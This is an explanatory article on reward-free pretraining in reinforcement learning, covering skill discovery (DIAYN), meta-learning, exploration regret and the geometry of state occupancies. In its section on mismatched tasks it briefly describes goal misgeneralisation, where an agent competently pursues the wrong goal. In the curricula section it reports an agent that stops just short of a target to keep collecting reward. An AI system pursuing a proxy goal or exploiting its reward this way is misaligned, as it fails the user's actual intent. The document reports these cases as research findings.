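# How reward-free pretraining shapes what an agent can later do with a user's reward

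## What is reward-free pretraining, and what happens when the user's reward arrives?

Reward-free pretraining is a way of training an artificial agent in two phases. During pretraining, the agent acts in an environment, or learns from recordings of one, without any reward from its user. The user then supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action by how much the user values it, and the agent uses what it has learned to seek high scores. Many researchers call this unsupervised reinforcement learning.

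The reasons for reward-free pretraining are mostly practical. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) observe in *Diversity is All You Need* that letting an agent try things out often uses almost no resources, whereas judging its behaviour takes human time. Many rewards are also sparse, meaning that the agent receives no signal until it happens to reach the goal, and an untrained agent may never do so.

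A household robot might spend a month alone in a house before its owner moves in. It can drive, open doors and pick things up. Nobody has told it whether its job will be fetching cups, watering plants or keeping the dog off the sofa, so it has to decide for itself what to do that month.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a reward

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state (where the robot stands, what it holds, which doors are open) and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives each action a probability in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning every step also yields a reward, and the aim, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define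 it, is a policy that maximises the expected value of the discounted return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the starting conditions, the discount factor and the reward function.

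A Markov decision process without its reward function is a controlled Markov process, the term that Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) use in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* for an environment with no task. The empty house is an example, and each errand the owner might want done turns it into a different Markov decision process. Gupta and colleagues assume that the physical rules stay the same after pretraining, so only the reward is new when the user arrives.

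Even without a reward, we can measure where a policy takes an agent. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) use the discounted state occupancy, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each region of the state space. For a region B, it equals (1 − γ) times the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in B at step t. A robot that circles the kitchen table has nearly all its occupancy in a few square metres. If its owner later rewards something in the attic, the robot has almost no chance of discovering this by following that policy.

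### The two phases in practice

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) combined the two phases into one procedure and used it to compare eight algorithms on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a robot arm. Each algorithm first trains for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward, which it computes from the agent's own experience. The benchmark then keeps the trained networks, empties the store of past experience, switches to the reward for one task, such as walking or flipping, and allows 100,000 more steps. It scores the agent relative to one trained only on that task for 2 million steps. Pretraining therefore lasts up to twenty times as long as training on the task's reward. For the household robot, that would mean a month alone, then a day and a half with the owner's reward. None of the eight algorithms solved the benchmark.

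What the robot can do with its recordings depends on how the user gives the reward. If the owner supplies a formula, such as one point for every minute that a clean cup stands on the dining table, the robot can apply it to everything it recorded during the month and pick out the useful moments. If she only says "good" when something pleases her, the recordings have no reward labels, and the robot has to act again to collect them. Pratticò and colleagues argue that this second situation is common where there are many tasks with sparse rewards, and that methods that pass on data or representations often overlook it. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a theoretical paper, partly addresses this problem by arguing that any exploration strategy with a guarantee must visit every significant combination of state and action many times, which provides enough experience to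 learn the reward function too. This helps only if the agent can repeat its exploration once the reward is available.

The ideas behind reward-free pretraining predate its benchmarks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) cites work on prediction-driven curiosity from 1991, on intrinsic rewards from 2004, and on empowerment (roughly, an agent's capacity to influence what happens to it) from 2005. Neural-network methods for learning many behaviours without a reward became more widespread in the later 2010s, and around 2020 theorists began studying how many samples reward-free exploration needs. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives in one common system.

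### What pretraining leaves behind

After the month in the house, the robot may have exploration data or a world model, a set of skills, features from which to reconstruct rewards, or a learning procedure that was itself learned. A single system may combine several of these, but each uses the user's reward differently.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent explores for a number of episodes, each a run from a starting state. Interaction then stops, and the agent must compute a good policy for whatever reward it receives. The simplest way to prepare for this is to keep the experience itself. The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) computes the policy from a stored dataset of visited states and actions. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021)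 keeps only an estimated model of the transitions, which any suitable planning program can then combine with the reward. A world model is the neural-network version of such an estimate, and the robot can use it to predict the consequences of a route without driving it.

To adapt an agent to a task, Keller and colleagues keep its world model and stored experience but replace the parts that choose actions and predict reward. They train the new parts for 5,000 updates with the model frozen, then unfreeze the model and let the agent gather new experience under the task's reward. They also test agents before this new experience is gathered, and call these tests zero-shot. They use the term more loosely than much of the literature does, because the new parts still train inside the model. On simulated bodies with joint-level sensing, performance on many of the 24 objectives matched that of an agent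 trained on the task's reward from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw only as images, the best result was 51% of such an agent's performance.

Reward-free pretraining can instead produce a set of skills. Each skill is a policy, and the agent receives a code as an extra input that selects which one is active. For example, code 3 might send the robot upstairs and code 7 to the back door. When the user's reward arrives, the simplest way to adapt is to try every code and keep the one that earns the most reward. Eysenbach and colleagues then fine-tuned the best skill, which learned benchmark tasks faster than a randomly initialised policy. They also trained a controller that chose a new skill every 100 steps for a simulated ant that had to visit waypoints in order. However, a set of skills can lack useful behaviours. The ant's skills included jumping and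 many curved walks, but none went in a straight line.

Features are a learned list of numbers φ(s) describing each state s, which the agent can use to approximate a reward it has never seen. Given the user's reward r, the agent looks for weights w that make the weighted sum w·φ(s) close to r(s). *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a simple linear regression. The agent has already learned during pretraining how to act for many values of w, for example by using successor features, so it can look up a policy as soon as it has w. This is the usual route to zero-shot reinforcement learning in the strict sense of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the agent returns a policy for the user's reward without further planning or learning.

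The last product of pretraining is a learning procedure. Gupta and colleagues define it as a function f that takes a record of states, actions and rewards and returns a policy. Meta-learning produces f by training across many tasks so that the agent learns new ones quickly. The robot practises finding out what is wanted by trying a room, noting whether a reward came, and trying elsewhere. Pappalardo's agent does this with a neural network that receives the whole history of past episodes as input, so it adapts without changing its weights. He prefers this to a policy that takes a description of the goal as input, because a user's goal may be unknown to the agent, may have no suitable encoding, or may be too far from the practised goals for the policy to interpret. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning needs far more training data than ordinary learning, and that a learning procedure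 fitted to its training tasks may generalise less well to others.

### How an agent sets itself tasks

A novelty reward gives the agent something to do during the month by rewarding it for reaching what it does not yet know. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, in which a network predicts the features of the next state from the current state and action, and the reward is proportional to the squared prediction error. The robot opens the cellar door because it cannot predict what is behind it. Once it can, the reward fades and the robot moves on. Other versions reward the agent for reaching states far from those in memory. Xie and colleagues also describe a well-known failure in which an agent in front of a television showing random noise may stay there because it can never predict the next picture. A less obvious problem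 is that the reward keeps changing, so the robot may have seen every room by the end of the month and still finish with a policy that rarely leaves the kitchen. Pratticò and colleagues therefore optimise the occupancy of the final policy directly.

The agent can also practise on random goals. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), some methods generate reward functions at random and train the agent to optimise them. Pappalardo takes goals from states that a separate search policy has reached. He keeps those of intermediate difficulty, which he measures by the agent's failure rate after it has had several episodes to adapt. The designer still chooses what kind of goal the agent practises, and this affects which users' rewards it is prepared for. In Pappalardo's grid worlds, a goal can be a count of each type of object or an exact arrangement of the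 whole grid, and he acknowledges that this choice builds in a view of which behaviours are worth mastering.

A third source of tasks, and the one with the most theory behind it, is mutual information. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z be the skill code and S a state that the agent visits while following it. The uncertainty about Z is its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), and H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty that remains for an observer who has seen the state. The mutual information is the difference:

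I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

Suppose the robot has two equally likely codes. If code 1 keeps it upstairs and code 2 keeps it downstairs, you can tell from its position which code is active. H(Z | S) is then zero and the mutual information is log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), the maximum for two codes. If both codes make it roam the house in the same way, its position gives no information about the code, and the mutual information is zero. If the robot spends half its time on the active code's floor and half on a landing shared by both codes, the mutual information is half of log 2.

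Eysenbach and colleagues turn this quantity into a reward in a method called DIAYN, after the title of their paper. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a code z from a fixed uniform distribution p(z). A second network, the discriminator, guesses the code from the current state, and q(z | s) is the probability it assigns to the true code. The policy's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z). With two codes, a state that identifies the code with certainty earns log 2, and a state on the shared landing earns nothing. The discriminator improves its guesses while the policy moves to states that make guessing easier. DIAYN also encourages randomness in each skill's actions, which pushes skills apart because a skill that acts randomly near states another skill visits will stray into them. In grid worlds, the skills divide the space along short borders and at bottlenecks, which in a house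 would be the doorways.

Skills can maximize mutual information without being useful or even covering much ground. Two codes that make the robot stand on neighbouring floor tiles also reach log 2 if the discriminator can tell the tiles apart. Xie and colleagues consider this lack of coverage a major weakness of the approach. DIAYN's randomness term counteracts this, but whether the skills suit the owner still depends on which differences between states the discriminator happens to detect.

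Each code has its own reward function, so a method of this kind also generates tasks, and the probabilities of the codes form a task distribution. Gupta and colleagues train their learning procedure on such a distribution. Every source of practice therefore carries a prior over rewards, which is a usually unstated assumption about what users are likely to ask for.

### Three results of a mismatch

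A task mismatch is a difference between the distribution of tasks an agent practises during pretraining and the distribution of rewards users later give it. It can do harm in three ways.

The mildest problem is slow learning. Gupta and colleagues note that the best learning procedure depends on the task distribution. For example, a robot should learn by moving its arms if its tasks involve handling objects, and its legs if they involve getting around. A household robot that practised mainly kitchen errands will search the kitchen first when its owner wants something from the attic. It can still succeed eventually, but it misses reward in the meantime. Gupta and colleagues analyse this loss as regret, the shortfall in reward relative to the best procedure for the same tasks.

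The agent may also be able to represent only part of the reward. Suppose the robot's features record where it is and what it carries, but not how much noise it makes. If an owner wants cups fetched quietly, the reward depends on both fetching and noise, and the regression can capture the noise part only to the extent that noise varies with position or load. More reward examples improve the estimated weights but cannot add a missing feature. How serious this limitation is depends on the method. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts methods tied to a predefined set of features with forward-backward representations, which can in theory represent any reward function.

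The last possibility is that the agent pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that the robot has learned a routine for driving to the kitchen during practice, and that every cup is there in the owner's first week. A reward for reaching cups then fits two policies, "go to the cups" and "go to the kitchen", and adaptation may settle on the second, which the robot already knows. The robot earns full reward until somebody leaves the cups in the bedroom. It then still drives skilfully to the kitchen, where there are no cups. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A benchmark that measures only the reward collected under the original conditions would not detect the problem.

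## How do self-generated tasks decide which later goals are learned quickly?

Gupta and colleagues calculate how long an agent takes to discover by trial and error what its user rewards, given where it tends to look. Practice on self-generated tasks during pretraining shapes where the agent looks, so the calculation links those tasks to how quickly it later learns each goal.

### Search time and the square-root rule

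The calculation begins with a simple task in which every episode has the same length and the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends the episode in the user's goal state, g, and 0 otherwise. It does not know which state is g, so it can only end an episode in some state, check for a reward, and try again. Once it finds g, it returns there in every later episode.

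Let ρ(g) be the probability that an exploratory episode ends in g. The agent explores the same way until it succeeds, so the episodes are independent and it needs 1/ρ(g) of them on average. If the household robot ends one in twenty exploratory episodes beside the back door, it needs about twenty episodes to discover that its owner wants it there.

Each fruitless episode costs one unit of reward compared with an agent that knew the goal from the start. Search time therefore serves as a measure of regret. If users want goal g with probability p(g), the average is

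regret = Σ p(g) / ρ(g).

Strictly speaking, regret is measured relative to the best learning procedure for the same users, but for a given set of users this only subtracts a constant, so it doesn't change which way of searching is best.

The probabilities ρ(g) have to sum to 1, so the agent can look more often in one place only by looking less often in others. Suppose it moves a small amount of probability ε from goal a to goal b. The average search time falls by about ε·p(b)/ρ(b)² because of b and rises by about ε·p(a)/ρ(a)² because of a. At the best split no such move helps, so p(g)/ρ(g)² must be the same for every goal. This gives

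ρ(g) = √p(g) / Σ √p(g′),

where the sum runs over all goals g′. For the full derivation, Gupta and colleagues refer to Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. Under this rule, a goal that users want a hundred times as often gets only ten times as much of the search. The agent should keep checking unpopular places because the search time for a goal grows without limit as ρ(g) approaches zero.

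In reward-free pretraining nobody knows p, so Gupta and colleagues look for the search with the smallest regret against the least favourable users. With N goals and a uniform ρ, the search takes N episodes on average whatever the users want. With any other ρ, at least one goal has a probability below 1/N, and a user who wants exactly that goal waits longer than N episodes on average. Uniform search is therefore best in the worst case. An agent can learn to search uniformly by practising on goals drawn uniformly, because uniform search is also the best way to learn those goals.

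The same reasoning applies when practice is uneven. If goal g comes up in practice with probability q(g), and pretraining finds the best learner for this practice, that learner searches with ρ(g) proportional to √q(g). A goal that came up a hundredth as often as another therefore takes ten times as long to find once a user wants it. If a goal never came up, ρ(g) is zero and the agent never finds it.

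### An example with 100 goals

Suppose the house has 100 places where the owner might want the robot to end up. Ten of them account for 90% of requests, so each has a probability of 0.09. The other ninety share the remaining 10%, or about 0.0011 each. The table gives the average number of episodes the robot needs to find the place its owner wants.

| How the robot searches | Common goal | Rare goal | Average over requests |
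|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to requests | 11 | 900 | 100 |
| By the square-root rule | 20 | 180 | 36 |
| In random order, without repeats | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Common goals first, without repeats | 5.5 | 55.5 | 10.5 |

Under the square-root rule, the roots are 0.3 for a common goal and about 0.033 for a rare one, and they sum to 6 over all 100 goals. The robot therefore ends 5% of its exploratory episodes at each common goal and about 0.56% at each rare one, so the search times are 20 and 180 episodes. The average search time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 180 = 36 episodes.

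Trying each place as often as users ask for it, as a robot would if it imitated a record of past requests, is no better on average than uniform search. When ρ equals p, every term of the sum is 1, so the average equals the number of goals, however uneven the requests are. The robot finds common goals in 11 episodes, but the few owners with rare requests wait long enough to cancel the benefit. However, a robot that practised on goals drawn as often as users request them, and learned as well as possible from that practice, would arrive at the square-root rule.

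The last two rows of the table drop Gupta and colleagues' restriction to agents that keep no memory of failed attempts. Under that restriction, the robot may check the attic, find no reward, and check it again. A robot that remembers which places it has checked needs (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5 episodes on average if it searches in random order. If it also knows which ten goals are common, it should check those first, which lowers its average to 10.5.

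An agent that remembers its failures does best by trying goals in order from most to least likely, so practice only has to teach it the ranking, and the square-root rule no longer applies. Favouring the common goals also delays the rare ones less. It raises the wait for a rare goal from 50.5 episodes to 55.5, compared with a rise from 100 to 180 under the square-root rule. Much of the conflict between serving likely users and protecting unlikely ones therefore comes from assuming that the agent forgets its failures. With memory, a lopsided prior over rewards is acceptable as long as the search eventually reaches every goal.

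Intermediate rewards can shorten the search even more. If the robot earns more reward as it gets closer to the right place, it may need only a few episodes to find that place among a hundred. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards can make a different exploration strategy optimal.

### From skills to practice tasks

Drawing goals uniformly is easy with a list of 100 places and hard for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous sensor readings. Gupta and colleagues get around this with mutual information, this time between a skill code z and the final state s_T of the episode:

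I(s_T; z) = H(s_T) − H(s_T | z).

The first term is largest, at log N, when the final states are uniform over the N possibilities. The second is zero when any given code always leads to the same state. So an agent that maximises the difference produces uniformly distributed goals without anyone listing them. With 100 goals the maximum is log 100, or about 4.6, and the agent needs at least 100 codes to reach it.

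In practice they use DIAYN, which departs from this ideal because its discriminator looks at every state in an episode rather than only the last, and because it works with a few dozen codes. Eysenbach and colleagues show that in a grid world, DIAYN's best solution divides the states evenly among the codes, and each skill spreads its time evenly over its share. A practice task then amounts to being somewhere in a region rather than reaching a particular tile. Lee and colleagues study a method that trains an agent to visit states according to a chosen target distribution, and they find that mutual-information methods such as DIAYN do almost the same thing. However, these methods lack a term that rewards each skill for entering states it has rarely visited, which helps to explain their poor coverage. This kind of training can also produce only a limited number of distinct skills.

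DIAYN keeps practice evenly spread over the codes because it fixes their probabilities in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method that learns both the skills and how often to practise each one. On a simulated running robot, the earlier method came to select its more diverse skills more often. The others then received no training, and soon it practised only a few. In the search calculation, q(g) had fallen close to zero for most of what the robot could have learned.

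Gupta and colleagues call this approach unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning. Their algorithm first runs DIAYN, then discards the skills and keeps the discriminator, D(z | s). Each code z defines a practice task whose reward is log D(z | s). The algorithm draws these tasks at random and passes them to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

MAML looks for starting weights θ from which ordinary training makes fast progress. For each practice task z, it takes a trial step

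θ_z = θ + α ∇J_z(θ),

where J_z is the expected return on that task, ∇J_z(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights raises this return fastest, and α is the size of the step. It then adjusts θ to raise J_z(θ_z), the return after the trial step, averaged over the practice tasks. For the household robot, good starting weights might produce a policy that wanders through every room, and that a single reward in the attic would turn into a policy that goes to the attic. When the user's reward arrives, the agent trains on it in the ordinary way from θ.

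MAML fits the assumption that the agent has no memory of failures. If an episode brings no reward, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change, so the agent explores the same way in the next episode.

### What the first experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated bodies: a point that moves around a plane, HalfCheetah, and Ant. HalfCheetah is a running robot with six action dimensions and 17 sensor readings, and Ant has eight action dimensions and 111 readings. In the evaluation tasks, the point and Ant had to reach target positions, and HalfCheetah had to run at target speeds. DIAYN generated 50 practice tasks for the point and 20 for each of the others. The results are averages over 20 evaluation tasks and three random seeds.

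On all three bodies, the agent learned the evaluation tasks faster than an agent that started from scratch, one pretrained on a novelty reward, and one that fine-tuned the best DIAYN skill. The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative because both agents used DIAYN. The advantage must come from practising how to learn the tasks, since having the skills alone did not produce it.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the trained discriminator with an untrained network with random weights. This network still assigns a different reward function to each code, but nothing has selected these rewards to be distinct or reachable. Practising on them still sped up later learning for the point and the ant, although DIAYN's tasks generally worked better, especially on the more complex bodies. Part of the benefit therefore depends little on which tasks the agent practises. Practising almost any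 set of tasks in the same environment helps the agent learn how its body responds and how to use a reward to change its behaviour.

An agent that practised on hand-designed tasks of the same kind as the evaluation tasks learned very quickly at first. An agent that practised on self-generated tasks had caught up after 100 steps in the point environment and also caught up quickly in HalfCheetah, but it stayed behind in the ant environment. When the hand-designed tasks did not match the evaluation tasks, the agent often did worse than with self-generated tasks. The search calculation predicts this for a narrow practice distribution aimed at the wrong goals. Gupta and colleagues mention the result only briefly and do not measure how far off the mismatched tasks were, so it provides little evidence of how fast performance falls as the mismatch grows.

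They also plotted the self-generated tasks against the evaluation tasks. The practice was broad but did not cover all the evaluation tasks, and much of it consisted of jumping and falling over. They conclude that the method tolerates a considerable mismatch. However, the choice of evaluation tasks somewhat favoured the method, because they all concerned where a body is or how fast it moves, which both change whenever an agent practises moving at all.

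### Different practice, different strengths

Pappalardo ran a more direct test in his grid worlds. He gave two agents the same environment and algorithm and varied only the kind of task they practised, to see which later goals each would learn. He pretrained one agent on object counts and the other on exact arrangements of the grid, then gave both 20 episodes to adapt to standard tasks that neither had seen.

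The agent that had practised object counts reached an average return of 0.75 on a task of unlocking a door, and 0.68 when it also had to pick something up. The agent that had practised exact arrangements scored 0.02 and 0.00. In a large empty room, where the task is only to walk to a target, the agent that had practised exact arrangements did better, scoring 0.53 against 0.23. This is probably because an exact arrangement includes the agent's position, so the agent can meet many such goals just by walking to another tile, whereas to change an object count it has to act on an object. The walking result is less certain than the unlocking result, because Pappalardo ran only four seeds and the scores in the empty room varied widely between them.

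Pappalardo also compared his agent with one pretrained by DIAYN, and his reached more than twice as many test goals within 20 episodes. When he fine-tuned both on a fixed set of tasks, DIAYN's lead over training from scratch was small and short-lived. With more pretraining, DIAYN's results after adaptation rose at first, then levelled off or even declined, while his agent kept improving up to 5 billion steps. He attributes much of the difference to the choice of practice goals. Variants of his method that collected candidate goals by random wandering adapted somewhat in the first episodes and then stopped improving. But even his best agent earned no reward on 60% of the test tasks in two of the three benchmarks.

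Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, come close to testing the case where q(g) is zero, although designers, not the agent, chose the practice rewards. They trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with a reward for walking. The trained agent could also handle rewards for standing and running, which call for similar behaviour, but not rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. In another experiment, an agent had to reach goals in a windy plane, and none of the training goals were in one quarter of it. A second mode of the same agent, which estimates the user's reward by regression on features learned without any reward, did significantly better in that quarter than conventional meta-learning. It was still improving after 20 episodes, although it never had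 more than three in training.

The reward-free mode has limits too. Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent on 45 robot-arm tasks, and it failed on five new ones in both modes. It did learn a simple new reward for moving to a hidden target, which the experimenters chose from states the agent had already visited while exploring. This suggests that an agent can handle a new reward if it requires behaviour the agent already has, but that learning is much harder if the behaviour is new.

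### Practice that changes with the learner

Gupta and colleagues fix the practice tasks before meta-learning starts. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, let the tasks change as the agent improves. Their method collects the agent's recent behaviour, sorts it into 16 clusters, and turns each cluster into a task. The reward for cluster z is

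r_z(s) = λ log q(s | z) − log q(s).

Here q(s | z) is the density of state s within the cluster and q(s) is its density over all clusters. The first term rewards the agent for reaching states typical of the cluster, and the second for reaching states that are rare overall. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make the agent explore more. After the agent practises these tasks, the method sorts the enlarged collection of behaviour again, and the cycle repeats five times. The agent is a recurrent network that carries information from one episode to the next, so it can remember where it has already looked.

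Jabri and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room with five objects, which the agent saw only through a first-person camera. The user's reward depended on the distance to one of the objects. After four episodes of 50 steps each, the agent succeeded in up to 71% of cases when the room's layout had stayed the same since pretraining, and in 59% when the positions changed and the target objects were new. Agents without this pretraining, and agents pretrained only to explore, needed more than a hundred times as many steps with the reward to do as well on a single task.

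Agents from later cycles transferred better than agents from earlier ones, so reorganising the tasks helped. A version that learned all its skills before starting meta-learning, much like Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, did worse. According to Jabri and colleagues, its tasks may have been just as diverse but were harder for an untrained learner to learn. The search calculation assumes that the agent becomes as good as possible at whatever it practises, so it doesn't account for the fact that a well-spread set of tasks can be too hard to start with.

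The results depend somewhat more on the users' tasks than they appear to. Jabri and colleagues chose which trained agents to report by testing them on ten held-out tasks of the same kind as the final ones. This was reasonable because the pretraining objective doesn't measure whether the agent is becoming more useful, but a developer with no examples of users' rewards could not select agents this way. Pretraining also took about a million episodes, compared with roughly 400,000 for an agent that trained on the true tasks from the start.

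The agent also sometimes worked out which object the user wanted, moved towards it, and stopped just short, where it could keep collecting the reward for being close. This behavior fits the tasks it had practiced better than it fits what the user wanted. Transfer was weaker on a simulated robot arm that had to push an object to a target. Jabri and colleagues suggest that the clusters followed whatever was visually distinctive in the scene, which was often not the object's position.

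### Does the "no free lunch" theorem rule this out?

A general objection to preparing for unknown tasks comes from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states, roughly, that no search method outperforms any other on average over all possible problems. If users might want anything, practice that helps with some rewards must hurt with others, and pretraining should have no overall benefit.

Gupta and colleagues reply that the environment's dynamics stay the same across tasks, and that the agent can learn them in advance. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor and takes 20 steps, each to the left or right, can follow 2²⁰ (about a million) different sequences but end up in only 21 places. An untrained agent that steps at random almost always finishes near the middle. It reaches the far right end only if all 20 steps go right, so it needs about a million episodes on average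 to find a goal there. An agent that has practised reaching all 21 places equally often needs 21. The practised agent is slower if the goal is in the middle, where the untrained one needs only about six episodes. Averaged over the 21 places, practice reduces the search time from roughly 105,000 episodes to 21.

The gain depends on assuming that users care about where the agent ends up. Gupta and colleagues extend their analysis to tasks that reward the agent only if its whole trajectory (every state and action in the episode) matches one the user has in mind. Such tasks can represent far more than reaching a goal, such as reaching it while avoiding something dangerous. The same mathematics applies with trajectories in place of goals, and the search that does best in the worst case is now uniform over trajectories.

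This guarantee is of little practical use. With four actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ trajectories, about 1.1 trillion. At one episode per second, an agent that searched them uniformly would need about 35,000 years on average to find the right one. An untrained agent can already search this way in a deterministic environment with the same actions available at every step, because choosing each action at random samples trajectories uniformly. The "no free lunch" objection therefore holds in full for this set of tasks, and even the best possible pretraining teaches the agent nothing. Gupta and colleagues use the trajectory result as an upper bound on the worst-case regret for ordinary rewards, which depend on single states and actions, and they acknowledge that the bound is generally loose.

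Their reply also holds only if the dynamics stay the same. Grigsby and colleagues pretrained agents without rewards in a grid of coloured cells, and the agents adapted well to new rewards as long as the layout was fixed. When the agents trained on several layouts in which different cells were neighbours, their performance collapsed. It recovered once they received an additional component that estimates the current layout from recent experience. The knowledge of the dynamics that makes pretraining worthwhile is therefore specific to a particular environment, unless the agent also learns to recognise which environment it is in.

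Even with fixed dynamics, an agent can learn from its environment only which states exist and how to reach them. Jabri and colleagues say their results have a "no-free-lunch issue", because some gap will always remain between self-generated tasks and users' tasks, and they expect it to widen in more complex environments. In the house example, a month of exploration can teach the robot to reach all 100 places, after which its search takes 100 episodes on average, or 50.5 with memory. Cutting that to 36, or 10.5 with memory, also requires knowing which ten places its owner is likely to choose, which the robot cannot learn by exploring an empty house.

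## Can one pretraining run prepare an agent for every reward?

In a small environment, an agent that explores for long enough can collect data from which a planner can find a near-optimal policy for any reward. Learning skills by maximising mutual information prepares an agent for fewer rewards, because the skills usually include only a few of the policies that users' rewards might require.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

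*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by its discounted state occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends in each state. In an environment with |S| states, these |S| shares sum to 1, and we can plot the policy as a point with the shares as its coordinates. If a robot in a three-room house spends 80% of its discounted time in the kitchen and 10% each in the living room and the attic, we plot its policy at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

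The occupancies that policies can produce form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. It has no dents because policies can be mixed. If the robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy lies halfway between theirs, and there is always a single policy with that same occupancy. Each corner, or vertex, is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state.

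A reward that depends only on the state is also a list of |S| numbers, so it is a direction in the same space. Apart from a factor of 1 − γ, the expected return of a policy with occupancy ρ is

Σ ρ(s) r(s),

where the sum runs over all states. Maximising it means going as far as possible in the direction r without leaving the polytope. The farthest point is always a vertex, or an edge or face that includes vertices. So for every reward some vertex is optimal, and every vertex is optimal for some reward.

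An agent with one policy for each vertex would therefore only have to pick the right policy for any such reward. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set of policies the vertex discovery problem.

### Why mutual information yields so few skills

Let ρ_z be the occupancy of skill z, and let ρ̄ be the average occupancy of all the skills, weighted by their probabilities p(z). The mutual information from the earlier sections is then

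I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄), with D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Maximising mutual information therefore pushes the skills as far as possible from their average.

Maximizing mutual information places each skill at a vertex of the polytope, because replacing a point inside the polytope with the vertices around it would raise the mutual information. All the skills also lie at the same KL divergence, d, from the average. If one were farther away than another, giving it more probability would raise the mutual information. For the same reason, no other vertex can be farther than d from the average.

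The equal distances limit the agent to at most |S| distinct skills if the polytope's vertices are not concyclic, as Eysenbach and colleagues assume. The average occupancy has |S| − 1 free coordinates, since its shares sum to 1, and d is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄) = d, so |S| skills give as many equations as unknowns and fix both the average and the distance. Another vertex could satisfy the same equation only by coincidence, which the assumption rules out. With three states the polytope is flat, and the argument is similar to how three points determine a circle that a fourth point rarely falls on.

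There can be far more vertices than skills the agent learns. A deterministic policy chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| such policies, and in some environments each has its own vertex. With 10 states and 3 actions, the agent learns at most 10 skills, but there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 vertices.

It may learn even fewer than |S| skills. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states in which it learns only two. To see why, suppose the three-room house's polytope is a triangle with the corners in this table, perhaps because the attic stairs are so awkward that the robot can never spend more than 20% of its time there.

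| Policy | Kitchen | Living room | Attic | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the kitchen | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Favour the living room | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Favour the attic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average of the kitchen and living-room policies | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |

With only the kitchen and living-room policies, each used half the time, the mutual information is 0.31. Adding the attic policy and using all three equally often lowers it to 0.22, because the attic policy is close to the average. The robot therefore never learns the attic policy as a skill. If an owner later rewards time in the attic, the best available skill keeps the robot there 10% of the time, although 20% was possible.

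Adding codes does not help. If the robot must use three codes equally often, as in DIAYN, giving two of them the same kitchen policy, which yields 0.28, is better than learning the attic policy. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) proves a similar result for an agent with two states and equally likely skills. In that case, going from three skills to two raises the mutual information because three skills must overlap.

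Two other ways of generating skills also miss vertices. One learns a policy for each state-action pair, with a reward only for that pair. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which none of these policies is optimal when the reward is for being in either of two states. The other includes actions in the mutual information, which raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills. In their example with three states and four actions, this method still found only three of the six vertices, no more than when actions were left out.

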